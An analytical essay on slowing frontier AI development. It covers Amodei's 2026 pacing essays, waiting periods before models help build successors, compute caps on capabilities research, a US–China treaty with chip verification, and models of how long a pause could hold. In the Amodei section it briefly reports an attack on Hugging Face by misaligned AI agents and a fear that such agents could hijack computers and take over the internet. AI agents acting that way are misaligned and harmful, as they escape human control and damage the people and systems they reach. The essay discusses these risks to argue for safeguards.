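Anyone who can control how fast AI develops can change AI timelines instead of trying to predict them. Suppose a safety project takes five years. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving before the project ends, and about a one-in-ten chance of arriving within three years. If governments could delay its arrival by two years, the project would finish too late only if AI would otherwise have arrived within three years. The chance of finishing too late would halve without any improvement in forecasting.

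A two-year delay is less useful to people who expect transformative AI soon. Someone who expects it in 2027 would then expect it in 2029, which is still too soon for a five-year project.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping progress, while a pause stops it temporarily. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

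### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown himself. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

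Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

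In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he outlines a US law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside groups they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators check that companies' safety practices are adequate and work as described.
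4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. The government paces the frontier.

The government could block the commercial release or internal use of models that posed an unacceptable risk, so the law would cover a company that automated its research without releasing anything. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

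The speed limit is the most specific of the five. The recommended rule would make a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, which the company says freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The newspaper attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors.

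### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by only 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model. But it is much shorter than all the waits combined, because the company continues its research with the last model it was allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 60-day wait, the company works at two thirds of the speed the new model would allow, so it loses 20 days. Over six models, it waits 360 days but loses only 120.

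Those six models together make research about 11 times as fast. If companies reached the same speed through 25 smaller improvements of 10% each, each wait would add about five and a half days of delay, for a total of about 136. In this simple model, the total delay therefore depends mainly on how much AI ends up speeding up research, and much less on the size of each step. A government could be fairly confident that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by months rather than years, even if it had little idea when it would otherwise arrive.

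The arrival date itself is much harder to estimate. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model but assumes that AI is slower to learn which improvements on a test will matter in real use. It predicts that AI will surpass top experts in every field in February 2029. Using the AI Futures Project's rate of learning instead moves the date to June 2027. That 20-month difference, from changing one assumption, is nearly five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

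The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar to Gould and Bostock's. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. So roughly one and a half to three of the extra months would come after AI research was fully automated, when people would need them most. This would lengthen a three-month window by at least half but add little to a five-year one. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

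The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days if all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that, and about a tenth of a year, the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two".

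### Limiting computing power for research

A larger delay would require companies to do less capabilities research, whichever models they use for it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on such research. It would work in four steps:

1. The company logs all its computing work, including who ran it, on which chips and for what.
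2. It sorts the work into categories, such as serving customers, research on capabilities and other research, with AI doing part of the sorting.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as something other than capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's computing power before the cap and about 20% after it, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labeling capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

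Larsen and Dean (2026) introduce the same proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pre-training run six weeks later | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
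| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they could share mistakes. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

Verified reports of how companies allocate their compute would be useful even to a government that preferred waiting periods before deployment. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing a waiting period requires much the same audit, because a company could secretly run its newest model on unmonitored chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), slightly prefer caps but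 would ideally combine the two policies, because caps slow research immediately and waiting periods have longer-term benefits.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

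The group therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try very hard to negotiate a lasting slowdown. American companies would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then move as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the United States tried to slow China down.

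One version of the agreement is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's AI computing power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

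In Plan A, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. Four months after publishing the plan, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. The plan's policies may still be good, but anyone who had treated 2029 as a deadline would have had to revise their own plans almost immediately.

### How a treaty could work

The other version, Plan S, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. People could keep using existing AI, but the treaty would limit the training of new models according to the number of computing operations involved:

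| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is below the scale of several models that already exist. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

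Limits on computing power alone would not be enough. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations could produce a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design reduced the operations needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress. They would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

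A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also check whether permitted training runs used unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such a ban, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some aren't ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

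Many treaty proposals also rely on chips that can measure and report their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this technology does not yet meet the standard governments would need. Scher and colleagues propose relying on inspectors at first instead, which is more intrusive and may reveal companies' secrets.

### How long a pause could hold

A treaty lasts only while each country expects to notice cheating early enough to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a treaty would last. In the model, the leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI, but the follower may secretly continue.

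The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*, while learning from the leader's work closes a fraction of whatever gap remains, δ. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months.

As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so its progress slows. In Gan's fuller version of the model, where copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

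That time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and the follower's research would go faster if it cheated. So monitoring has to detect cheating sooner to deter it. The last column shows how soon it must be detected on average, using payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average detection time needed to deter it |
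|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The detection times can be this long because, in the model, a one-in-three chance of detection before the follower catches up is enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country is willing to pay for monitoring that finds cheating in 18 months on average, but not for faster monitoring. The agreement can therefore hold until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not work even at the start.

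These months aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the actual payoffs. But they show a real problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts 60 months. The agreement stops holding because the countries keep adding chips, so a treaty that also limited new chips could last longer. A treaty could also last longer if both countries did the same verified safety research, which extends the agreement to about month 25 in Gan's example.

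The benefit also depends on what happens after the pause. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A two-year joint pause reduces it to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, but only to 79% if that programme runs to completion.

### Would slowing down help less careful countries?

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues also think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

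Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American lead is in computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, enough to make its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match the Chinese company's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that racing also causes delays, since safety failures had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its companies' computing power or export controls failed.

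Slower American progress would also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced secrets to steal. If copying accounts for as much of China's progress as Gan assumes, this effect could be large.

The effect of a slowdown depends on its form. In Gan's model, a waiting period before new models may help with research lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the world's total risk if the follower keeps racing. The waiting period slows the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for uses other than research spreads the delay more evenly. This is a good reason to prefer such caps on research computing to waiting periods if no agreement with China is in sight, though it comes from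 a single model with invented risk figures.

Häggström thinks a company should stop even if no rival does, because anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay doing so. Supporters call this position Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. Its practical case depends on raising awareness, because if a company's exit gained only a few months, governments would have to be persuaded to act in that time.

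### Would progress ever resume?

A pause could last longer than anyone intended. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models, and if a pause ended that expectation, they might not resume funding afterwards. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, so if he is right, even a temporary halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

Pacing is less exposed to this problem because companies can keep earning money. Under Dean and Larsen's cap, the computing power that serves customers more than doubles. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, which shows that a short delay need not frighten investors but is little evidence of how they would react to a five-year halt. Even then, the chips and the knowledge of how to build models would still exist, so a permanent end to AI development seems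 less likely than a long and expensive interruption.

A more likely problem is that progress resumes too fast after a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. In Gan's model, companies keep adding chips during a pause, so their research capacity doubles every year. After two years, progress at the same level of capability would be four times as fast as before. Such a pause could delay the takeoff but also shorten it, which would hurt any plan that needs a long window. Continued limits on research computing after the pause would prevent the sudden jump.

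### Would a pause come too early?

Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal was that nobody could have used the extra time well, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong.

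Some work did not depend on better models, though. Governments could have spent the extra time learning to track chips, and companies could have improved their security. Mathematical research on agency doesn't need powerful models either. Amodei's point is strongest for alignment experiments, which are also what most companies rely on.

Scher and colleagues would rather stop AI development too early than risk waiting to learn more from it, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Once such a model exists, a treaty has to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires much more intrusive inspections. By then, more chips will also have spread around the world, possibly to secret government facilities.

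Both arguments can be right, since the best time to learn from AI is just before the best time to stop developing it. Without a forecast, it is hard to stop at the right time. Timing matters less for a gradual slowdown than for a full stop, because companies can keep studying slightly better models and have more time to study each one.

### The forecasts that remain

Slowing AI development still requires judging when to start. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause now, until alignment and security have improved a lot, because he thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months. Jurkovic's advice to campaign for a slowdown also relies on a short forecast. Someone who shares Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation could reasonably want to start later.

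The starting date of a pause matters most for a country that acts alone. Suppose its lead allows it to stop for 12 months before a rival catches up. If it stops in 2027 and AI would not have become dangerous until 2032, it will have no lead left when it needs one. An agreement that both countries can verify makes the date much less important, because neither loses its position by stopping early.

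People also disagree about how long safety research needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two, Lifland expects to need many years, and Scher and colleagues prepare for decades. Scher's group avoids naming a date by setting conditions for ending the halt, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods work. But a treaty that weakens as chips and algorithms improve may fail before researchers meet those conditions, so governments still have to compare how long safety research needs with how long the treaty can last.

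The third forecast is how far ahead the leader is. This lead determines how long one country can wait, and estimates of it differ depending on whether people measure model quality, research speed or the number of chips. But unlike superintelligence, the lead already exists, so intelligence agencies can estimate it now and correct their estimates every few months.

### Preparing to slow down

A government can build the ability to slow AI before deciding when to use it. It could require audited reports on computing power, test the inspections and give an agency the legal authority to impose a cap. Leicht expects governments to try to pace AI development eventually, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

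Suppose it takes nine months to set up the audits and one month to impose a cap once they work. A government that starts only when it sees danger needs ten months, during which time horizons grow almost sevenfold at the current pace. A government that already has the audits needs one month, during which time horizons grow by about a fifth. The second government can therefore wait for much better evidence before acting. It can also correct a mistake by raising or lowering the cap. By contrast, a law that fixed a two-year pause from January 2028 would start too late if AI became dangerous in 2027, and could end long before the danger if AI became dangerous in 2035.

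If AI comes late, the government will have paid for some audits and learned a good deal about how companies use their chips. The main risks are that inspectors leak secrets and that the government abuses its power to audit, as it could abuse a power to block releases. These are smaller harms than stopping useful research for years at the wrong time.

The ability to slow down has to be maintained, though. As algorithms improve, a secret project needs fewer chips, and an auditor who could once ignore a small data centre may have to inspect it. Work on this ability also has to start early enough. If Christiano is right, an effort that takes nine months may be too late for a danger that arrives in six, and only a crude pause would be fast enough.

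Being able to slow AI development could also lead officials to put it off, since they could always slow it next month. Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful partly because it imposes a small slowdown now, and Lifland values it as practice even though it gains little time. A government could do the same by starting with a loose cap and tightening it automatically unless companies met agreed safety conditions. It would still need a rough forecast to set the first cap, but companies would then have to justify going faster, instead of officials having to prove that danger was near.

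Building the ability to slow down is therefore more robust than choosing a date to do so, except for people who think the danger is only months away. They have reason to want a pause now, with the audits built during it. The AI Futures Project recommends something close to this.
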